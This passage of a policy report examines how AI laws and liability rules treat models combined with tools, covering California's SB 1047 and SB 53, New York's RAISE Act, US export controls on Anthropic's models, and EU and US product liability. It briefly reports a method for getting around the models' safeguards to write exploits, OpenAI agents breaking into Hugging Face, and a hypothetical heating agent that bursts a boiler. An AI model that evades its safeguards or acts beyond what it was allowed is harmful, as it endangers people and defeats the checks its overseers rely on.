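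In February 2024 Senator Scott Wiener introduced a California bill, SB 1047, that counted giving a model tools as modifying it. The original text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), defined a "posttraining modification" as any change to a model's capabilities after training. Its examples included further training, removing safeguards, combining the model with other software, and "providing the model with access to tools or data".

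The bill also defined a "hazardous capability" as a model capability that people could use to cause certain disasters that would be significantly harder to cause without such a model. One example was $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts had modified the model to demonstrate it. If a model could break into a power company's network only with a debugger and an expert's scaffold, the bill would still have attributed that ability to the model.

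Before training a model, a developer would have had to determine whether it could reasonably rule out a hazardous capability, with a safety margin and an allowance for later modifications. This would have meant judging what the model, once trained, might do with tools that other people had not yet written.

The bill kept its tools clause to the end but dropped its definition of hazardous capability. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), which analyzes the March version, still lists the rule about outside experts. In June, amendments set out in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) replaced hazardous capability with a list of "critical harms" and kept the tools clause. The clause is also in the final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which both houses passed in August.

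The final text of the bill called a copy of a covered model combined with other software a "covered model derivative". It required the developer to assess the risks of derivatives as well as those of the model, and to explain how its tests dealt with post-training modifications. A firm that added software to a covered model did not become a developer unless it also fine-tuned the model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. The bill described the danger in terms of the whole system but gave the duties to the company that trained the model.

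Under such a rule, a developer can't dismiss a danger because another firm supplied the tools. But the developer has to foresee what those firms will build, which Goemans and colleagues doubt anyone can do reliably. The final bill softened the duty by requiring only reasonable care. It also excluded harms from a model combined with other software if the model "did not materially contribute to the other software's ability" to cause them.

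The Assembly committee's analysis called the requirements "not onerous". They applied only to models that cost over $100 million in computing to train and broadly matched risk assessments that developers already claimed to carry out. Governor Gavin Newsom nevertheless vetoed the bill and convened a working group, whose June 2025 report became the basis for a narrower law.

### What SB 53 counts

That law is SB 53, which California enacted on 29 September 2025. The text, archived by AGORA as *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), defines an "artificial intelligence model" as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs. The EU uses almost the same wording to define an AI *system*, so the word "model" in SB 53 does little to settle whether the law covers the model alone or the whole system with its tools.

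The narrower term "frontier model" means a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A foundation model is one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks, so a model that only designs proteins is outside the law regardless of its training compute. The operation count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications by the developer. As in the EU, tools and scaffolds don't count toward it.

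A company that trains a frontier model is a frontier developer. It must publish a short report with each new model, on matters such as intended uses and restrictions, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. A *large* frontier developer, one whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year, must also publish a framework that sets out its capability thresholds, assess catastrophic risks and summarise the results. A start-up with $50 million in revenue could therefore train a model as capable as the market leader's without having to publish any risk assessment.

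SB 53 has no equivalent of the tools clause. It does require a new report when a developer releases a "substantially modified version" of a model, but each large developer explains in its own framework how it decides what counts as substantial. A large developer that connects its model to a debugger therefore uses its own criteria to decide whether it must file a new report, while an integrator that connects the same debugger has no duty under the law.

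Tools still matter indirectly, through the definitions of catastrophic risk and release. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on or release of a frontier model will contribute materially to a disaster that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. Releasing a model includes making it available for "combination with other software". A large developer that can foresee customers attaching hacking tools to its model therefore has reason to include those tools in its assessment, much as the EU's code of practice requires.

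The definition also depends on how people run the model. A cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out with no meaningful human oversight. An agent's unattended attack on a hospital network meets that condition, but an attack in which a criminal approves each step may not. The two attacks could use the same weights and differ only in a permission setting in the scaffold. Expert-level help with a biological or chemical weapon counts regardless of human oversight.

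### The two exclusions in practice

SB 53 excludes some risks from the definition, including those from information that the model outputs if that information is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model.

If a user asks a frontier model how to make a toxin and the model repeats a procedure from a published textbook, the exclusion applies, and the developer can leave that risk out of its assessment. The exclusion probably does not apply if the model instead takes fragments from a dozen public papers, identifies a conflict between two of them, and produces a working procedure that no one had published in that form. However, the law does not specify how similar two forms must be. The result is the same whether the model learned the fragments in training or found them with a search tool.

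Under SB 53, a developer cannot call information public merely because a rival's chatbot provides it, since the information must be available from a source "other than a foundation model." This wording solves a problem that uplift researchers face, in which the baseline for comparison rises with every model release. SB 1047's final version was looser because it ruled out only covered models as public sources, so a developer could have pointed to a model below the compute threshold.

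The exclusion for other software covers harm that a frontier model causes in combination with that software, if the model "did not materially contribute to the harm". For example, the exclusion applies if a specialist uses a protein-design program to create a dangerous molecule and asks a frontier model only to tidy the file names. It does not apply if a novice states a goal and the model chooses the program's inputs, runs the program two hundred times and picks the best design, even though the program produced the molecule.

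The law is harder to apply to cases in between, such as the invented uplift trial described earlier, in which specialists succeeded 50% of the time with the design software and 55% with the software and a model. SB 53 doesn't define "materially", so a developer could argue that five percentage points is too little, and a regulator could reply that it is a lot when the outcome is a mass-casualty weapon. The law also doesn't specify a baseline. The software and model together raise the success rate by 35 points over that of specialists with only the internet, who succeeded 20% of the time.

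The novice's case might have come out differently under SB 1047. The bill's final version referred to the model's contribution to *the other software's ability* to cause harm. A developer could have argued that the design program was just as capable without the model, which only supplied an operator. SB 53 refers to the model's contribution to the harm itself, which makes that argument much harder.

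The maker of the design program has no duty under SB 53 in either hypothetical. The model's developer has to deal with the risk if the model contributed materially, and otherwise the law does not cover the risk. The exclusion may also change few outcomes, because the main definition already requires the developer's conduct to contribute materially to the disaster.

The legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risks in future and may need further legislation. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and of the two kinds of developer. It must consider whether outsiders could verify that a model is covered, which favours using compute over any measure that depends on private scaffolds.

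The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes how amendments narrowed the bill. In response to opponents' concerns, the amendments removed independent audits and excluded foundation models below the compute threshold. The revenue test also rose from $100 million to $500 million.

### New York's version

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now uses California's definitions. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 but wrote that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". On 27 March 2026 she signed amendments that align the Act with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026),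 repeats both of California's exclusions almost word for word.

| | SB 1047, final text | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in training compute, or a heavily fine-tuned covered model | Foundation models over 10^26 operations | Same as SB 53 |
| Revenue test for the fullest duties | None | Over $500 million | Over $500 million |
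| Tools added after training | A post-training modification that the developer's tests must address | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Independent audit | Every year from 2026 | Not required | Not required |
| Status | Vetoed | Enacted September 2025 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |

The two enacted laws differ mostly in enforcement. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident in California and 72 hours in New York. New York also requires large developers to register with an office in its Department of Financial Services, which has opened registration, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The state's attorney general announced an enforcement unit on 17 November.

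That office can write rules to implement the Act and may consider requiring developers to report or publish more. It could perhaps ask them which tools and scaffolds they used in their tests. Any such requirement would still apply to the companies that train models, since the Act gives integrators no duties. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has also enacted a frontier-AI law, and describes all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

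### Classified benchmarks under the June 2026 order

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for testing the "advanced cyber capabilities of AI models". They also had to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", a definition that uses neither compute nor revenue. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic espionage and protects government networks, decides which models qualify.

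Developers can then volunteer to let the government use a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. They can also work with the government to choose those partners. The order states that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licensing requirement.

A test of ability can identify a dangerous model that the state laws would miss because it took little compute to train. But the order does not specify the tools, scaffold or computing budget that testers should use, and these can determine the result. For example, Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the budget limit in the UK AI Security Institute's test, so a model that would cross the threshold with a larger budget could go uncovered if tested with a smaller one.

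The order also doesn't mention safeguards, so it doesn't settle whether the NSA should test with the filters on or off. That choice could affect the results, since Fable 5 and Mythos 5 could have scored differently on the same hacking test despite sharing their weights.

The NSA could also attach its own hacking tools to a model. This would realistically test what a hostile intelligence service might do, but the score would partly measure the agency's tools, and the developer could not reproduce it. The order also refers only to models, so it does not clearly cover a system like AISLE's scanner, whose cheap model might score poorly by itself.

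Secrecy makes these choices hard to check. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's analysis, warns that developers may not know in advance whether their models meet the threshold, and that the criteria will not go through the usual public consultation. A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* adds that the order has no criteria for selecting trusted partners. One benefit of secrecy is that developers can't train a model to do well or badly on tests they have never seen.

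Ropes & Gray also predicted that companies could come to feel obliged to follow the voluntary framework. The government put much stronger pressure on one company ten days after the order.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could access Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic said it could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

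The letter used export law in two new ways. First, it treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. An earlier rule, the AI Diffusion Framework, had covered weights. Second, it treated using a model over the internet as an export. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that remote use of software is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it had none. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority.

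Whether a rule controls weights or access matters a great deal for an agent. A control on weights stops a company from sending them abroad, but ordinary customers never receive them. A control on access covers the running service, including its filters, and potentially every product built on it. Mayer Brown warns that if the department extended this reasoning, any company offering AI-driven cloud products could face the same treatment, particularly one selling tools that find software vulnerabilities.

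The government lifted the restrictions in stages. On 26 June a second letter allowed Mythos 5 to go to approved organisations and their foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter's list of exemptions and notes that controls remained for everyone else. Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, stayed blocked. Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic said access would return the next day. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that Anthropic had added more safeguards.

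Although the letters named models, the decisions depended on features of the systems. The less restricted version came back first because the government trusted the people who would use it, and the public version came back after a change to its safeguards. In Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick refers to the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models, meaning the risk that they would reach people who shouldn't have them. That risk depends on filters and customer checks as well as on the models' abilities.

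### The government's reasons and the rival systems

The Commerce Department did not publish the June letter or explain it publicly when it acted. Reuters obtained a copy, and *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026) relays Reuters' account that the letter cited possible use by military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown, citing press reports, adds that an American company had told officials about a way around the models' safeguards. The method reportedly gave users the full ability to find unknown flaws and write exploits for them.

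Anthropic disputed the seriousness of the weaknesses in its safeguards, calling them minor and common to other AI models, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). Just Security notes that the government had not explained why it singled out Anthropic, which the Department of War had designated a supply-chain risk in February. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

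By June, AISLE and Vidoc had used publicly available models to find several of the same flaws as Mythos Preview, and GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos Preview in one simulated attack. If the government mainly feared that foreign spies would discover unknown flaws, blocking two models left the spies other ways to find them. A military intelligence service is also better placed than almost anyone to build a good scaffold around a weaker model.

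This evidence weakens the government's case less than it seems to. Most of it concerns finding flaws, but Mythos Preview's clearest lead was in turning flaws into working attacks, which reportedly also worried the officials. The tests also used Mythos Preview, released in April, so they are only indirect evidence about Mythos 5. For 19 days, the restriction may have denied foreign services a real advantage in writing exploits. It also took the models away from companies that were using them to repair software, though some got Mythos 5 back after two weeks.

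### Whether this amounts to licensing

OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Mayer Brown describes what appears to be the same launch without naming the company. The firm says the developer showed the government what its models could do, began the release with a small group of partners whose identities it had shared with officials, and called this a "short-term step" towards wider release within weeks.

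Lawfare's article argues that the result is a licensing system in practice. The executive order disclaims licensing, but that disclaimer applies only to the part of the order that contains it, and the Commerce Department relied on a different law when it required a licence from Anthropic. A developer that has just seen a competitor lose its best products overnight is unlikely to treat the next government request as optional.

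The comparison with licensing is limited because a licensing system normally has published conditions, and a company that meets them can expect approval. Here the threshold is classified, the order has no criteria for choosing partners, and the Anthropic controls were imposed and lifted by letter. Axios calls the arrangement ad hoc. This may be worse for a developer than an ordinary licence, because the developer can't tell whether a better filter, a shorter customer list or a less capable model would satisfy the government. Mayer Brown suggests that the department could instead publish a control based on technical parameters once it has identified which ones concern it. The department would then have to decide whether those parameters describe the weights or the service.

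China's draft export controls of 16 October 2026 make that choice more explicitly. They list 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, so they could cover a scaffold as well as a model. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would control the deployment of restricted models overseas but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The American letter, by contrast, restricted remote use, which was the only access Anthropic's customers had. The Chinese draft also exempts technology that is already public through papers or open-source releases, and it would simplify licensing for open-source exports. A foreign firm could therefore download published Chinese weights and attach any tools it liked.

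## Liability when a model and its tools cause harm together

Safety rules and export controls aim to prevent harm. After harm occurs, a court has to decide who pays, even if a model and several tools caused it together.

Injured people can usually seek compensation in two ways. In a negligence claim, they must show that the defendant was careless. In a strict product liability claim, they must show that a product was defective, and the maker has to pay even if it was careful. Strict product liability covers only products, so it matters whether a court regards a model as a product, a component of one or a service. If the product is the whole system, the model is a component, and the court has to decide whether the model's developer is liable for harm caused by what the integrator built.

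### Why everyone can be a cause

Suppose an integrator sells landlords an agent that runs the heating in blocks of flats. The agent uses a developer's model, another company's program for reading the boiler pressure, and a connection that lets it change the boiler's settings. One night the agent raises the pressure until the boiler bursts. The explosion burns a tenant, ruins her furniture, and destroys the landlord's boiler and the computer that held the rent records.

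Courts usually start with the "but for" test, under which a defendant's conduct is a cause of the harm if the harm would not have happened without it. Here, nothing would have sent the command without the model, the boiler would not have received it without the connection, and the agent would not have been running if the landlord had not bought it. Everyone involved therefore counts as a cause, much as the successes in the earlier example could be credited to either the strong model or its tools.

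Lawyers narrow the test by asking whether the defendant's mistake, rather than its mere involvement, caused the harm. For the developer, they ask whether the boiler would still have burst if the model had not had the alleged defect. Courts then ask whether harm of this kind was foreseeable. These questions can still leave several companies potentially liable. If the model confused two units of pressure and the integrator had set no upper limit, correcting either mistake would have saved the tenant, so both are causes.

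The test can also leave no one liable. Suppose the pressure program gave a false reading, the model confused the units, and either error alone would have burst the boiler. Each company could then argue that the accident would have happened even without its error. American courts generally reject that argument and treat both errors as causes.

When an agent causes harm, it is often hard to find out what happened. *Acting with AI* (2026) contrasts a person who asks a model to draft an email, and reads it before sending, with one who asks an agent to book the cheapest flight. The agent may search, compare prices and pay without the user seeing any of it. A California law, AB 316, stops defendants from escaping liability just by arguing that the AI acted autonomously, but it leaves open which company should pay.

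### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

For products that reach the market from 9 December 2026, EU countries must apply *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) in place of the product liability rules from 1985. Each country has to pass its own law to implement the directive. On 4 December, Januschewsky (2026) noted in *Neue Produkthaftung* that Austria's parliament had not yet received a government bill.

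The directive makes software a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud, and treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers. It doesn't mention AI models by name, but its definition of a component covers any intangible item that someone builds into a product or connects to it, as well as any digital service the product needs to perform one of its functions. A model that the integrator reaches over the internet fits that description well, so the model's developer would gain little by calling it a service. Published weights are a less certain case, because the directive excludes information and "mere source code", and a file of weights does nothing until other software runs it. A court would probably still treat the weights as software, because they determine how the agent behaves.

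A product is defective if it lacks the safety the public is entitled to expect. Courts must consider the product's foreseeable uses and the foreseeable effects of other products used with it. A warning does not make an unsafe product safe. A manufacturer whose product can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm from that behaviour.

The integrator is liable for its own product and for any defective component that it built in or authorised. The component's maker is also liable if the component was defective and made the whole product defective, unless it can prove that the fault lies in the design of the finished product or in instructions from the product's manufacturer. This defence is probably the most important clause in the directive for a model developer, but to prove it the developer needs evidence about a system that another firm designed.

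Liability for tools that customers connect themselves may depend on whether the integrator authorised them. An integrator does not authorise a component merely by making a connection technically possible, recommending certain brands or failing to forbid others. But if a television maker presents a video app as part of the television, the maker is liable for defects in the app even if the buyer has to download it from another company. Similarly, an agent's provider could be liable for a connector that it advertises as a feature, but might not be liable for one that a customer wrote.

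A firm that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it to others or puts it into service, becomes a manufacturer too. It can escape liability by proving that the defect lay in a part it did not change. Where product safety law sets no other test, a modification is substantial if it meets two conditions:

- It changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee.
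- It creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.

The first condition is awkward for developers that follow the EU's code of practice, because they try to foresee what people will attach to their models. The more uses a developer's risk assessment covers, the harder it becomes to argue that a customer's change was substantial.

The rules on evidence may help the tenant more than any of this. She has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but a court can order the companies to disclose evidence and must presume a defect if they refuse. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. She doesn't need to work out whether the model or the pressure program failed, because the integrator is liable for both.

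Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, and only for injury, damage to property and loss of data. It excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes, any data used for work, and purely financial losses. The tenant can therefore claim for her burns and furniture, but the landlord cannot claim under it for the boiler or the rent records. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) likewise says that a firm selling a money-handling agent under its own brand is liable without fault for harm to people, but not for money the agent loses. Many of the most likely accidents with agents, such as a deleted company database or a payment to the wrong account, thus fall outside the directive, and victims have to rely on contracts or national negligence law.

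The European Commission proposed a second directive to make negligence claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October, while a leading centre-right member said the AI Act was enough. One Green member wants the rules to cover testing and development. The product directive probably doesn't cover these stages, because a manufacturer isn't liable if it proves that it never put the product on the market or into service. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own, after OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in the summer. Hugging Face could not have claimed under the product directive because it is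 a company.

### The American component-parts doctrine

American product liability is mainly state law, but the states largely agree on how to treat component suppliers. Under Section 5 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of the law that many courts adopt, a supplier is liable if its component is defective and the defect causes the harm. A supplier of a sound component is also liable if it substantially participates in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration makes the product defective, and that defect causes the harm.

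*Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation*, decided by the Supreme Court of Tennessee in 2001, concerned an accident much like one in which an integrator switches off a model's safeguards. McArthur Davis worked at a microwave oven factory, on a line of Komatsu metal presses. Each press had a light curtain, an infrared beam that stopped the line if anything crossed it. Another company, Orii, had drawn the layout to the factory owner's specifications, with a robot inside the last press's beam, so the line could run only with that curtain off. Davis reached in to remove a piece of scrap, a colleague restarted the line, and the press crushed his hand. A federal trial court ruled for Komatsu, finding that its presses were not unreasonably dangerous when they left its factory. The federal appeals court then asked the state's supreme court whether Tennessee recognised the component parts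 doctrine, and the court confirmed that it did.

Courts defend the rule on the grounds that if suppliers were liable for every machine containing their parts, they would need to hire experts to inspect designs they had no role in. Goemans and colleagues doubt whether developers can foresee other people's scaffolds, which supports applying the same rule to models.

Substantial participation can mean designing a component specially for the product or helping to choose which component it needs. Building to a buyer's specifications does not count, and neither does technical advice by itself. A developer that sells the same model to everyone would therefore usually be safe if the model is sound. One that adapted its model to the heating agent and helped decide what the agent could do without approval would be at risk. (SB 53's exclusion for models that did not "materially contribute" to a harm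 sounds similar, but it concerns which risks developers must assess, not who compensates victims.)

Srinivasan (2026) doubts that the doctrine suits groups of agents from different companies. The doctrine assumes that components stay fixed, but one agent may choose another during a task, in which case no human selected the combination that caused the harm. The objection is weaker if an integrator built the first agent and gave it permission to choose, because a court could treat that permission as a design decision.

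### Google's role in *Garcia*

The best-known attempt to apply the doctrine to an AI model is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024 after becoming dependent on chatbots in the Character.AI app. She sued the app's maker, its two founders and Google, where the founders had earlier developed a language model called LaMDA. The May 2025 order decided only whether her claims could proceed, so the judge had to assume her factual allegations were true.

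Google argued that the app contained no proprietary Google parts. The judge agreed that Google would not be a component supplier just because the app used technology similar to LaMDA, which Google had made public. But Garcia had also alleged that the founders invented and first built the underlying model at Google, and that Google contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design. The judge held that these allegations were enough to treat Google as an alleged component maker.

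On substantial participation, the judge relied on Garcia's claim that the app could not have existed without Google's cloud service and specialised chips. This part of the reasoning seems weaker, since cloud companies supply chips to many customers and technical services alone are not supposed to count as substantial participation. The allegation that Google had tailored its services to the app maker's needs, which the judge noted elsewhere in the order, is a better reason.

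The defendants also argued that the app was a service, not a product. The judge treated it as a product for claims about its design, such as the missing age checks and the chatbots' human mannerisms, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in conversations. That distinction should cause less trouble with agents, because a command that raises a boiler's pressure doesn't express an idea to a reader.

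The case never reached trial, so nobody established whether Google had supplied a component or whether the model was defective. Google told Law360 that it had not created or managed the app "or any component part of it" (*Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*). Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reports that a court filing of 7 January 2026 showed a settlement with all the remaining defendants, including Google. The court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

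Later American cases have mostly concerned chatbots too, and give little guidance on tools. In February 2026, a California court coordinated twelve cases alleging that ChatGPT caused psychological harm, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). In Florida, OpenAI is asking a federal court to dismiss three suits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is not a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

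Claimants can win in negligence even if a court declines to apply product liability. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features, although the court had declined to extend product liability to social media, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*.

### Who pays for the boiler

The outcome of the tenant's claim depends on what went wrong. The American column applies if the court accepts the agent as a product and the model and pressure program as components.

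| What went wrong | Who pays the tenant under the EU directive | Who pays in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| The weights are defective: the model confuses units of pressure in any system | Integrator and developer | Integrator and developer |
| The permissions are reckless: the integrator set no pressure limit | Integrator, and the developer only if its model was also defective and its design defence fails | Integrator, and the developer only if it substantially participated in the design |
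| The tool is faulty: the pressure program reports a false reading | Integrator and the program's maker | Integrator and the program's maker |
| A malicious caretaker orders the agent to burst the boiler | The caretaker under national law, and the integrator if a safe agent would have refused | The caretaker, and the integrator if the agent was defective and the crime foreseeable |

Defective weights would be the hardest to prove. Every model makes mistakes, so the developer would argue that its customers knew this and that the integrator should have set a limit. The dispute would then shift from the weights to the missing limit. The tenant's lawyers could respond by running the same weights in other scaffolds. If the model confuses the units in all of them, the defect is probably in the weights. If it does so only with the integrator's prompt, the integrator will find it hard to blame the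 developer.

The case of the missing limit is close to *Davis*, and the developer should usually win. Its position would be worse if its engineers had recommended letting the agent work without approval. If the integrator had supplied a limit and the landlord had switched it off, the tenant could sue the landlord for negligence. She would have a claim against the integrator only if the agent was defective, for example because it made the limit too easy to switch off.

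Liability for a faulty pressure program depends on who wrote it and who connected it. If a volunteer published it as free software outside any business, the directive exempts the volunteer and the integrator pays alone. If the landlord connected the program without the integrator's authorisation, the tenant can claim from the program's maker. She might also argue that the agent was defective, because it should have detected that the pressure reading was low while the boiler was overheating.

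The two regimes differ most in the case of the malicious caretaker. The EU directive does not reduce a manufacturer's liability for a defective product when someone else's act contributed to the damage. American courts may find that a crime breaks the chain of causation if the defendant could not have foreseen it. OpenAI makes a similar argument in the Florida State litigation, saying it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That defence would be harder to use for an agent explicitly ordered to burst a boiler, because the harmful purpose was in its instructions.

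If an American court did not regard the agent as a product, the tenant would have to prove carelessness. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, would make this easier by giving negligence law a malfunction doctrine like the one in product liability, which lets a claimant use the malfunction itself as evidence. The paper would also let people recover some economic losses when a model behaves much as a human wrongdoer would. That could help victims of the financial accidents that the EU directive leaves out.

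### Dividing the bill

Finding several companies liable does not settle how much each one pays. Suppose the tenant loses €900,000, and a court holds the developer 30% responsible, the integrator 60% and the maker of the pressure program 10%.

Under joint and several liability, which the directive requires, the tenant can collect the whole €900,000 from any of them. If she chooses the developer, it can try under national rules to recover €540,000 from the integrator and €90,000 from the program's maker. If the integrator is bankrupt, the other two must cover its share. Some American states use the same rule. Others limit each defendant's liability to its own share in some or all cases, and there the integrator's bankruptcy could leave the tenant without the €540,000.

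The percentages are a judgement about how serious each party's fault was, and contracts often change who ultimately pays. The directive forbids contracts that reduce what the victim can claim, but it lets an integrator agree not to recover a small software firm's share from that firm. This protection would be available to a small toolmaker but not to a large model developer.

### Developer or integrator

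An article in Lawfare argues for holding developers ultimately responsible. Developers choose the training data, the model's design and its safeguards, so they are well placed to prevent faults, and they can spread the cost across all their customers through prices. Economists call the party that can prevent a harm most cheaply the "least cost avoider".

The argument is convincing for a fault in the model's weights, because every integrator receives it. Suppose 200 integrators use the model that confuses units, and each would have to spend €10,000 to catch the error. If the developer can correct it in training for €400,000, the total cost falls by €1.6 million. A missing pressure limit is the opposite case, because the integrator can add one for a few hundred euros, while the developer may not know that its model is running a boiler.

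A rule that always made the developer pay would give the integrator less reason to add the limit. The developer could protect itself by raising prices, forbidding customers to connect the model to machinery, or requiring them to reimburse it. Some careful integrators would then lose access because others were careless.

If integrators alone had to pay, developers would have less reason to fix faults only they can fix, though they would still worry about losing customers. Many integrators are too small to cover the damages from a serious accident. A firm with €200,000 in assets cannot lose more than that, so without insurance it has too little reason to prevent a €900,000 loss.

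Joint liability deals with the second problem by making a richer company pay too, but only if that company is legally responsible for something. The component rules in both regimes therefore seem a better starting point than a general preference for either side. Under these rules, the developer pays for defects in the model, and the integrator pays for harm caused by how it used a sound model. *AI Liability Along the Value Chain* (2025) also builds on the law of component suppliers, and suggests weighing each party's expertise, what it could foresee, how much it participated, and when precautions would be most efficient. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, similarly finds that AI largely fits traditional liability rules. Those rules work less well if nobody can tell which part failed, so an integrator that keeps good logs is more likely to pass the cost on to the right company.

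Open-weight release changes the incentives again, because the developer cannot charge risky users more, cut off their access or correct their copies. If it had to pay for harm caused by every system built on its weights, it might publish only weak models or none. That would be a serious loss for a translation model, but if a model writes working exploits, discouraging its publication might be the purpose of the liability rule.

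The EU directive takes a middle course by exempting free and open-source software only if it is developed or supplied outside commercial activity. This would protect a university that published a model as open source. A company that gives weights away to attract customers to its paid services is probably acting commercially and so could be liable. An integrator that builds exempt weights into a product bears the full liability for their defects, which gives it a reason to test them more carefully or to buy from a developer it can sue.

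The directive may also place fewer duties on developers that publish their models' weights, which is irreversible, than on those that keep their models on their own servers. A developer that can still update its model remains liable for defects its updates introduce and for failing to supply necessary security updates. A developer that has published the weights could argue that its control over existing copies ended at release, and that it is liable only for defects present at that time.

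## Which actors each choice of target reaches

A court can make a company pay only after the damage is done, and only if the victim can find the company. To prevent the damage, a government has to decide in advance what or whom to regulate. Its rules can target a model's weights, the deployed system, the developer, the powers delegated to an agent, the cloud provider that supplies the computers, or the supplier of a dangerous tool.

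| Target | Trigger | Whom the rule binds | Who escapes | What enforcement requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Training compute, or a dangerous ability that shows up in tests | The model's developer | People who build scaffolds and tools later, and anyone running a published or stolen copy | Training records and test results, preferably before release |
| Deployed system | The system's purpose, or its ability as a whole | The provider that offers it to others | Anyone who builds a system for private use | Finding the risky products among thousands and retesting them when they change |
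| Developing organisation | Spending on AI research, or revenue | A few large companies, in everything they do with AI | Small developers, most integrators and users of published weights | Company accounts, regular disclosures and perhaps inspections |
| Delegated powers | How much an agent may do without approval | Whoever builds or operates the agent | Operators who ignore the limit, or who approve each step of a crime | Records of the agent's actions and a way to trace it to its operator |
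| Cloud provider | A customer's identity, or signs of misuse | Companies that rent out computers or run models for customers | People with their own hardware or a provider abroad | Identity checks, and monitoring that protects customers' privacy |
| Supplier of a dangerous tool | What the tool does | Its author or seller | Anyone who already has a copy of the software | Checks on orders for physical goods; for software, action before publication |

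A law can combine several targets, as California's SB 53 does with its tests for training compute and revenue.

### Regulating products or companies

Goemans and colleagues use "system governance" to mean governing the systems that people build on leading models. If building a model into a system makes the model significantly more capable, they think the system's provider is best placed to take at least some responsibility for the risk. The provider could run its own tests and add safeguards, as model developers do. The model's developer could help by explaining what its own tests were for and where they fell short.

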